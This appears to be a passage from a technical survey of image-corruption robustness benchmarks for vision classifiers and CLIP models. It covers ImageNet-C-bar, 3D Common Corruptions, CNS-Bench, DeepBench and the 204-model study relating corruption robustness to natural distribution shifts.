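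If resemblance explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the image recognisable to people. They sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions with five levels each, and kept only those on which an ordinarily trained network had nearly the same average error as on ImageNet-C. From the remaining sets, they chose the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C-bar, the resulting benchmark, includes sparkles, concentric sine waves, cloud-like "plasma" noise and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. Its severity levels are based on a classifier's errors, which spread over the five levels roughly as they do in ImageNet-C.

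The table gives the average error of ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. All images were corrupted in memory, which avoids the extra compression in ImageNet-C's released files. The last two columns give the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
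| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which combines many different transformations, perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On the newer corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half.

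Mintun and colleagues tested whether the new corruptions are simply harder, using five models that owe their robustness mainly to factors such as their architecture or a larger training set. The models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent rise.

The size of the shrinkage depends heavily on which ten corruptions are in the set. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. DeepAugment with AugMix cuts the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

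Mintun and colleagues recommend that researchers hold back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, as they do with test images. ImageNet-C's validation corruptions are too similar to its test corruptions to serve this purpose. Mintun and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that robustness to synthetic corruptions will carry over to real photographs that resemble them, and probably not to others. For CLIP, the comparison would have to include any damage already present in its web images, a problem that the later benchmark LAION-C addresses.

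### 3D Common Corruptions

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the depth of each point in the scene to make corruptions more realistic. For fog they take the standard optical model,

$$I(x) = R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d(x)}\right),$$

where $R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ is the distance to the camera, $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ sets its thickness. With $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, a dog 2 metres away keeps 82% of its original colour and a hill 30 metres away keeps 5%.

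Focus blur also depends on distance. The program divides the scene into layers by depth and keeps either the near or the far part sharp. It blurs the other layers according to their distance from the sharp part, then recombines them. For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps behind objects and combines the resulting views. Nearby objects smear more than distant ones, as they do in a photograph from a moving car. For lighting, the program adds lamps to a 3D model of the scene, so that shadows fall where objects block the light.

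The full 3D Common Corruptions set has 20 corruptions, including video compression, changes of viewpoint and objects partly hidden behind others. ImageNet-C includes neither of the last two, but hiding one object behind another requires a 3D model with labelled objects, which ImageNet photographs do not have. For ImageNet, Kar and colleagues estimate depth from each photograph with the neural network MiDaS.

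They support this shortcut with a test on indoor scenes of known depth. A model's errors on images made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth. In another test, errors under their focus blur correlated at 0.80 with errors under blur from Adobe After Effects, a professional program, while flat defocus blur gave a weaker match. Both tests used a model that predicts surface orientation, so the evidence for object classification is indirect.

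Fourteen of the corruptions have five severity levels. Kar and colleagues set these with SSIM, a measure of how well an image preserves the local structure of the original. For corruptions with a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, they matched each level's average SSIM to ImageNet-C's. For the others, they kept the levels within a similar range. Matching the levels makes the benchmarks easier to compare, but it also copies any unevenness between ImageNet-C's levels.

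Models that do well on ImageNet-C generally do well on the 3D version too. The exceptions resemble those on ImageNet-C-bar. ANT, a method that trains on noise chosen to be difficult, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matches it on the 3D corruptions. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helps much less on the 3D corruptions than on ImageNet-C.

### Zero-shot CLIP on the 3D corruptions

In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) studied 84 zero-shot CLIP models. Their main comparison on 3D corruptions included only models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so that differences in training data would not obscure the effect of the image encoder. They applied fog, flash, near focus, far focus and two kinds of motion blur at severity levels 1, 3 and 5.

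Tu and colleagues divided the models by encoder type. Convolutional networks build their description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. For each type, they plotted accuracy on corrupted images against clean accuracy and fitted a line. The line for convolutional encoders was steeper under every corruption, and the gap in slope widened as severity rose from level 1 to level 5, especially for fog and for blur from a camera moving forwards. They concluded that convolutional encoders are more robust to 3D corruptions.

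A steeper slope means that corrupted accuracy rises faster as clean accuracy rises. Among weak models, the steeper line can still be the lower one, so a convolutional model does not always beat a transformer with the same clean accuracy. Other evidence from the same study does favour convolutional encoders, which were better at finding the same physical point in two views of a scene, particularly when the viewpoints were far apart.

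Training data also made a large difference. The table gives mean accuracy over the six corruptions at level 5 for two sizes of transformer encoder. DFN-2B and MetaCLIP are filtered or balanced collections of web images.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 32% | 38% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 35% | 45% |
| LAION-2B | 34% | 42% |
| DFN-2B | 40% | 50% |

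Training the smaller model on DFN-2B instead of LAION-2B raises its accuracy by 6 points, almost as much as moving to the larger encoder and keeping LAION-2B. Tu and colleagues also report each model's average accuracy over ImageNet and six natural test sets, and within each column of the table, the models rank in the same order by that average as by the accuracy shown. This is some evidence that models more robust to corruptions are also more robust to natural shifts, but better data may simply make a model better at recognising everything.

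Tu and colleagues also compared CLIP models with conventional models of similar overall accuracy on ImageNet photographs labelled for features such as unusual pose, colour or size. The CLIP models did better on six of ten features, including shape, texture and colour. They did worse on unusual poses and on objects only partly in view, a weakness that corruption tests would not reveal because ImageNet-C varies neither.

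### CNS-Bench and changes in ranking

Most realistic test sets record only whether a condition such as snow is present, not how severe it is. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to vary such conditions gradually. It covers six weather conditions, including snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight styles, including paintings, cartoons and tattoos. The generator produces every image from scratch, so the images are neither corrupted photographs nor natural ones, but the experimenter controls the shift, as in a corruption test.

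The generator is Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a text prompt. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of the 14 shifts, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights, called a LoRA adapter. The adjusted weights are

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}},$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights and $s$ is the severity. At $s = 0$ the generator draws an ordinary picture, and a larger $s$ adds more snow or a stronger cartoon style. The adapter stays off during the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout takes shape, so the object keeps roughly the same form and position. The published images use scales from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, but the method allows any value in between.

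The scale is a generator setting whose visible effect varies. In a user study, the intended shift was clear in 24% of images at scale 1 and 84% at scale 2.5. Strong shifts can also destroy the object, so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2, another image model, to remove images that no longer matched their class. This left 192,168 of the 420,000 images. In a sample of 300, human checkers judged that 3 showed the wrong object.

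Tests of more than 40 classifiers showed that the ranking of the models can change with severity. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low scales but more at high ones. Under the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at all scales. When ImageNet-C's own contrast corruption was applied at seven levels, the ranking of the architectures by accuracy lost also depended on the level, so the effect is not limited to generated images.

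An average over the levels can hide such a change. The table compares CLIP ViT-B/16 with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using the accuracies that Dünkel and colleagues report over all 14 shifts. Its means and differences are calculated from those rounded accuracies.

| Scale | ConvNeXt-T (%) | CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | CLIP's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shift) | 92 | 87 | −5 |
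| 0.5 | 92 | 88 | −4 |
| 1 | 91 | 88 | −3 |
| 1.5 | 88 | 87 | −1 |
| 2 | 84 | 86 | +2 |
| 2.5 | 77 | 81 | +4 |
| Mean of 0.5 to 2.5 | 86.4 | 86.0 | −0.4 |

ConvNeXt-T is 4 points better than CLIP under the mildest shift, and CLIP is 4 points better under the strongest. Their means are nearly identical because leads in opposite directions cancel out. The choice of levels can also determine which model has the higher mean. Without scale 0.5, CLIP's mean is 85.5% and ConvNeXt-T's is 85.0%.

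The same cancellation affects ImageNet-C's corruption error. For two models $f$ and $g$,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f - \mathrm{CE}_c^g = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{s,c}^g\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

If $f$ makes fewer errors at mild corruption levels and $g$ makes fewer at severe ones, the numerator can be close to zero. Someone classifying lightly compressed images would want a different model from someone classifying badly damaged ones, but the single score would not help either of them choose.

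Subtracting clean error measures how much accuracy a model loses under corruption rather than how accurate it remains, so it does not solve the problem. On CNS-Bench, ConvNeXt-T has a slightly lower mean corruption error than CLIP (0.393 against 0.420), but CLIP has a much lower relative error (0.230 against 0.809). CLIP loses less accuracy at every scale from 1 upwards, but does not overtake ConvNeXt-T in accuracy until scale 2.

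The comparison may also make CLIP look better than it is. CLIP ViT-B/16 is about 14 points behind ConvNeXt-T on real ImageNet validation photographs, but only 5 points behind on unshifted generated images. The benchmark covers just 100 classes, and it uses CLIP to filter out images that no longer match their class, which may remove some that CLIP models would get wrong. On real photographs, the crossing might come at a higher severity or not at all.

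Dünkel and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs from OOD-CV, a collection of real images with unusual conditions. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% on generated weather up to scale 1.5, but was only 68.4% on OOD-CV's real weather photographs. They attribute much of the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a mixture of CNS-Bench and ImageNet images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of natural renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. Training on controlled shifts can thus improve accuracy on a natural shift that they closely resemble.

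### Corruptions chosen for a domain

A general corruption score may be of little use to someone who wants to classify medical scans or factory parts. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) built DeepBench to choose corruptions for a particular use. They gave GPT-4o a description of the domain and a list of 16 corruptions, including noise, blur, rotation, shadow, rain and clouds. They had it choose from the list ten times and kept the corruptions it chose in a majority of runs.

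GPT-4o chose changes in brightness and contrast for every domain. It also chose clouds for satellite images and grid-like warping for manufacturing, and never chose rain for medical scans. These choices are sensible, but they aren't evidence of how often such damage occurs in hospitals or factories, or how strong it usually is. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested several intensities of each corruption without calibrating them to real images from the domain.

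The comparison covers CLIP and two other models that match images to text, Google's SigLIP and ALIGN, all without further training. The error scores below are relative to CLIP ViT-L/14, so CLIP always scores 1.00. Lower scores are better. Clean accuracy gives every class equal weight.

| Domain | Clean accuracy: CLIP / SigLIP / ALIGN (%) | Mean corruption error: SigLIP / ALIGN | Relative error: SigLIP / ALIGN |
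|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 74 / 80 / 86 | 1.09 / 1.05 | 5.94 / 10.39 |
| Food photographs | 86 / 53 / 65 | 2.21 / 1.92 | 1.20 / 1.59 |
| Manufacturing | 80 / 71 / 80 | 1.16 / 1.16 | 0.82 / 1.56 |
| Medical scans | 97 / 59 / 71 | 3.42 / 2.64 | 0.99 / 1.03 |
| Facial expressions | 60 / 58 / 65 | 1.14 / 1.20 | 2.58 / 14.78 |
| Satellite images | 85 / 76 / 75 | 1.77 / 1.75 | 14.24 / 13.27 |

CLIP has the lowest mean corruption error in all six domains, but the models' ranking otherwise varies with the domain and the measure. ALIGN is the most accurate on clean driving scenes and faces but falls behind CLIP when the images are corrupted. Even mild noise reduces its face recognition accuracy to near chance. SigLIP has a lower relative error than CLIP in manufacturing and, by a small margin, on medical scans. It is still a poor choice for the scans because its accuracy on clean images is 38 points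 below CLIP's and it makes more than three times as many errors on corrupted ones.

The very large relative errors should be interpreted cautiously, because the measure magnifies differences wherever the baseline, CLIP, loses little accuracy. CLIP's lead may also be partly due to scale, since the CLIP model has a large image encoder and the SigLIP and ALIGN models are "base" versions. The tasks are narrower than their names suggest. The medical task is to tell types of scan apart, such as a chest X-ray from a mammogram, and the manufacturing task is to name the object, not to find a defect.

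In DeepBench, Koddenbrock and colleagues also compared CLIP models with different encoders, and transformers usually had lower corruption errors than convolutional ResNets. In manufacturing, however, ResNet-101 had a lower corruption error than all but one of the transformers. These results are not directly comparable with Tu and colleagues' apparently opposite finding on 3D corruptions, because the two studies used different measures, training data and corruptions. Koddenbrock and colleagues used mean corruption error, which high clean accuracy lowers, whereas Tu and colleagues compared how corrupted accuracy rises with clean accuracy.

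### Severity in the five benchmarks

The benchmarks differ in how they set their severity levels.

| Benchmark | Families of change | Number of levels | Basis for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital | 5 | Parameter values chosen by its makers |
| ImageNet-C-bar | Noise patterns, obscuring effects, warping | 5 | Errors of an ordinarily trained network, matched to ImageNet-C |
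| 3D Common Corruptions | Focus, camera motion, lighting, video, weather, viewpoint, occlusion and scale, noise | 5 for 14 corruptions; gradual for the other 6 | Structural similarity to the original (SSIM), matched to ImageNet-C |
| CNS-Bench | Weather, artistic style | 5 above zero; any value possible | Strength of the adapter in the image generator |
| DeepBench | Chosen for each domain from 16 corruptions | Several | Parameter values, not calibrated to the domain |

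## The 204-model comparison of corruptions and natural shifts

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested whether models that are robust to corruptions are also robust to natural shifts. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and collected about a billion predictions, roughly 100 times as many as earlier studies. They found that robustness to corruptions often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts. Much later research tests, qualifies or disputes this result.

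### Why clean accuracy gets in the way

Better classifiers tend to be more accurate on both corrupted images and natural test sets, so the two accuracies usually rise together. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared 39 models on 23 robustness measures and found that all the measures ranked the models in much the same order. When they tried to tell 12 groups of models apart by their scores, adding a robustness measure to ImageNet accuracy usually helped only a little.

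Clean accuracy can therefore make two kinds of robustness look connected when they are not. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) recommended colour distortions, such as saturation and hue changes, as good stand-ins for the natural changes between video frames. According to Taori and colleagues, the correlations behind that advice were close to 0.95. When they controlled for clean accuracy in their own data, the correlations were about 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to this control and partly to using more carefully checked videos.

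Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A has an accuracy of 80% on the standard test set and 75% under a shift, while model B has 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points and model A's by only 5, so Taori and colleagues call model A more robust.

### Effective and relative robustness

Comparing the two losses directly is not quite fair either, because the loss to expect depends on a model's clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy under the shift. The effective robustness of the model is

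$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with clean accuracy $x$ would have. A model with no special robustness has $\rho = 0$.

To find $\beta$, they took only standard models, which have no robustness training and no training data beyond the usual 1,000-class ImageNet set. They plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy and fitted a straight line after rescaling both. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline out in full:

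$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}(w \operatorname{logit}(x) + b), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The fit determines the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and expit is its inverse. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 90% means 9 to 1.

A straight line fitted to raw accuracies can predict values above 100%, which are impossible. The logit transform avoids this by mapping the range from 0 to 100% onto all real numbers. It also gives more weight to gains near 100%, so an increase from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 60%. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the trends were substantially straighter on this scale or the closely related probit scale.

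Suppose, for illustration, that the fit has $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$. The shift then halves an ordinary model's odds of classifying an image correctly.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean odds | Expected odds | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 |
| B | 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 |

An ordinary model that starts at 80% accuracy would lose about 13 points, while one that starts at 90% would lose about 8. Model A does better than this baseline and model B does worse.

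Effective robustness alone does not make a training method useful, because a method can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model with the robustness method and $f$ the same model without it,

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

A useful method should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, can achieve one without the other. In a test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness ($\rho$) but −8.5 points of relative robustness ($\tau$). They lost less accuracy than their low clean accuracy would predict, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the frames correctly.

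*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) instead defines effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Under that definition, two ordinary models on the illustrative line above would score 0.83 and 0.91, although neither is more robust than the baseline.

### The models and the test conditions

The collection includes 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Another 86 have some robustness method, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture. A further 30 had far more training data, including a billion Instagram images or JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million. (These published counts add up to 194, not 204.)

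Three of the seven natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The other four are two tests on each of two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and the YouTube-based YTBB-Robust. The single-frame test compares accuracy on one frame per video with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The neighbouring-frames test compares that single-frame accuracy with a stricter score, which counts the model as wrong if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames around the chosen frame.

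People had checked the labels in all these sets. Human accuracy is also about the same on ImageNetV2 as on the original ImageNet, so a perfectly robust classifier should be almost equally accurate on both.

The 38 corruptions cover 20 types, 18 of which appear in two versions, one from ImageNet-C's released files and one generated in memory. The types are the fifteen standard corruptions, the four validation corruptions and conversion to greyscale. With five severity levels each, the 38 corruptions make up 190 of the 213 conditions. The study also covers adversarial perturbations and a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles.

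### Few models leave the line

Among standard models, clean accuracy closely predicts accuracy on the natural test sets. The fitted line accounts for almost all the variation on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding) and for 95% on both ObjectNet and the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It accounts for 83% on YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's less well. Miller and colleagues later obtained an $R^2$ of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 with 219 models.

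Training a model on less ordinary data lowers its accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets, but the model stays on the line. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet images, the networks' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

Among models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the main ones above the line had much more training data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, and the best of the Instagram models was about 1.5 points above. These gains are small, and EfficientNet-L2, trained with JFT-300M, still lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M was 0.2 points below the line.

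ImageNet-A behaves differently because its makers used ResNet-50 to filter the images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 percentage points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines to the models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

### Averaged corruptions and ImageNetV2

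The central test compares two effective robustness scores for each model, one for average accuracy over the corruptions and one for ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues left out the standard models, which define the baseline, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.24 among the rest. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. The corresponding correlation for adversarial perturbations was −0.05.

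If the roughly 120 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation would run from about 0.06 to 0.40. Many of the models are variants of the same few networks, so the uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests. The relationship could be moderate but is unlikely to be strong.

Individual models show how far the two scores can diverge. The table gives figures for five of them.

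| Model and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under corruption (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.09 |
| EfficientNet-B8, AdvProp and AutoAugment | 85.4 | 71.9 | +0.51 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 85.1 | 64.8 | +1.54 |

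DeepAugment and AugMix raise ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 16 points but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.3. The ResNet-152 has almost the same clean accuracy as the augmented ResNet-50 and is 11 points worse on corrupted images, yet it does better on ImageNetV2. The last two models show the same reversal at higher accuracy.

The correlation varies widely between natural shifts. It is close to zero for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but about 0.6 for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.5 for those from YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues describe the video correlations as significant but not very strong. "Little or no transfer" is a fair summary for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but too strong for video frames.

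### Individual corruptions

An average over many corruptions could hide a few that predict natural robustness well. Taori and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for every corruption and every natural shift. The coefficients below use the released ImageNet-C files, except for the last row, which covers all the corruptions.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid, single frame | YTBB, single frame | ImageNet-Vid, neighbouring frames | YTBB, neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
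|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pixelation | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
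| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Brightness, saturation and the two blurs correlate more strongly with ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet than the average does. Pixelation correlates well with both kinds of video test but weakly with ObjectNet. JPEG compression is almost useless for predicting ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but its correlation with neighbouring video frames, 0.80, is the highest in the table. No corruption correlates strongly with all seven shifts.

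Adversarially trained models probably explain much of the pattern for neighbouring frames. They have unusually high effective robustness there but do worse than ordinary models on smooth, large-scale changes such as reduced contrast. Fog is a similar change, which would account for its negative coefficients. If so, the coefficients mostly separate adversarially trained models from the others and would be a poor guide to a collection without them.

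The file format also affects these correlations. For brightness and ObjectNet, the correlation is 0.48 with the released files but 0.11 with images corrupted in memory. For defocus blur, it falls from 0.39 to −0.04. Comparing 38 corruptions with seven shifts also produces 266 coefficients, so some of the highest are probably partly due to chance.

Training on a corruption does not necessarily help with a natural shift, even if robustness to the two is correlated. A model trained on saturation changes lost only 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary model, but it still lost 18% on the neighbouring-frames video test, compared with 19% for the ordinary model. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, hardly different from −0.36 with ordinary training.

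Training on pixelated images raised effective robustness to 1.17 points but reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 68.5%. The loss is much larger than the gain, so the model almost certainly classifies fewer of the new photographs correctly. Training on defocus blur reduced clean accuracy even further, to 31.9%, and gave an effective robustness of 1.3 points.

YTBB-Robust is an exception. On its single frames, the model trained on JPEG compression had 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 of relative robustness, and the model trained on pixelation had 5.4 and 2.0. YouTube compresses its videos, so JPEG training may have prepared the model for similar damage, but Taori and colleagues do not settle on a cause. These gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

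### DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R

*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, provides the main counter-evidence. It argues directly against an earlier version of this study, from 2019, which had results only for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Hendrycks and colleagues tested several training methods on ImageNet-R, their set of renditions.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced one of the methods, DeepAugment. It passes each training photograph through a neural network built to compress or sharpen images, while randomly changing the network's weights and internal values. The output still shows the object but has strange colours, textures and distortions. The classifier trains on both the original and distorted photographs. AugMix uses simpler operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours. Neither method uses the fifteen test corruptions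 of ImageNet-C.

The table gives error rates for ImageNet photographs and for renditions of the same 200 classes.

| Model and training | Error on ImageNet photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
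| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 6.8 | 58.7 |

Together, the two methods reduce the error on renditions by 10.7 points and leave the error on photographs almost unchanged, so better general accuracy cannot explain the improvement. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data reduces the error on renditions by only 1.1 points.

Taori and colleagues added these models and ImageNet-R to their own comparison, and their results agree. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, and a larger ResNeXt-101 trained the same way had 11.2. Both models also had very high effective robustness to the corruptions, at 14.2 and 13.2 points. Among all the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. It rose to 0.76 among models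 that used robustness methods other than adversarial training. A corruption test is therefore a useful guide to performance on renditions when choosing between augmentation methods.

The benefit does not extend to every natural shift. The same models have no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained classifiers on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. The ordinary ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. On French shopfronts, the error was 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment.

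Texture probably explains the difference. Renditions lack the natural textures that ImageNet models rely on, and both augmentation methods disturb texture during training. French shopfronts, by contrast, differ in architecture and design, and ImageNetV2's photographs have much the same textures as ImageNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested consistently helps with every shift, which is compatible with the 204-model results.

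Methods other than augmentation can also help. An adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness on ImageNet-R. The best models trained on extra data reached 29.1 points of effective robustness, but the Instagram images used to train some of these models may have included renditions.

### Limits of the 2020 comparison

Seven natural shifts are a small sample of the ways photographs can differ, and Taori and colleagues chose them because many researchers already used them. None of the shifts measures, for example, how well a model works for different demographic groups.

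The headline correlation is based on ImageNetV2, which is also a difficult test for any predictor because the models' effective robustness on it varies so little, from about −1.4 to 2.1 points in the published list. Each model's accuracy has a sampling error of almost a point, which is large by comparison. Much of this error cancels out because all the models are tested on the same images, but the remainder still makes such small differences hard to measure and pushes the correlation towards zero.

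Later models have not widened the range much. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examined 55 models pretrained on other data and then trained further on ImageNet. The highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points, although some of these models gained substantially on ImageNet-Sketch. The paper's explanation is that pretraining helps with images unlike any in the ImageNet training set, and ImageNetV2 contains few of those. A weak correlation on ImageNetV2 is therefore limited evidence about sketches or renditions.

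Measuring effective robustness also requires a reliable baseline for predicting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy, which some corruptions lack. On CIFAR-10-C, Miller and colleagues found a close linear fit between the two for fog ($R^2 = 0.990$) but not for Gaussian noise. If models with equal clean accuracy vary widely under noise even without special training, a model's distance from the fitted line is weaker evidence of what its robustness method achieved.

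Despite the result for averaged corruptions, a better choice of corruptions could still predict natural robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports selections that predict it better than the existing benchmarks. The link may also be closer when the natural damage resembles the synthetic kind. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues studied models that label the parts of driving scenes and found a strong correlation between mean performance on synthetic corruptions and on real bad weather and lighting.

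The collection predates CLIP and contains no zero-shot vision-language models. Adding them is difficult because the baseline uses ImageNet as the clean test for every model. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. When they used ImageNet accuracy to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2, the YFCC models appeared more robust. When they used accuracy on held-out YFCC images instead, the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust. Each group looked better when the clean test came from the same source as the other group's training data, so a zero-shot model's high effective robustness may partly reflect the choice of ImageNet as the clean test.

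## When corruption tests do predict performance on real images

The correlation of 0.24 in the 204-model comparison was between average performance on many corruptions and performance on ImageNetV2, whose photographs are mostly sharp and well lit. Researchers have since looked for conditions in which corruption tests better predict performance on real images. Some choose corruptions that cover many kinds of damage without testing the same weakness several times. Others compare corruption scores with accuracy on real photographs that are themselves blurred, badly lit or taken in bad weather.

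### Corruptions that overlap

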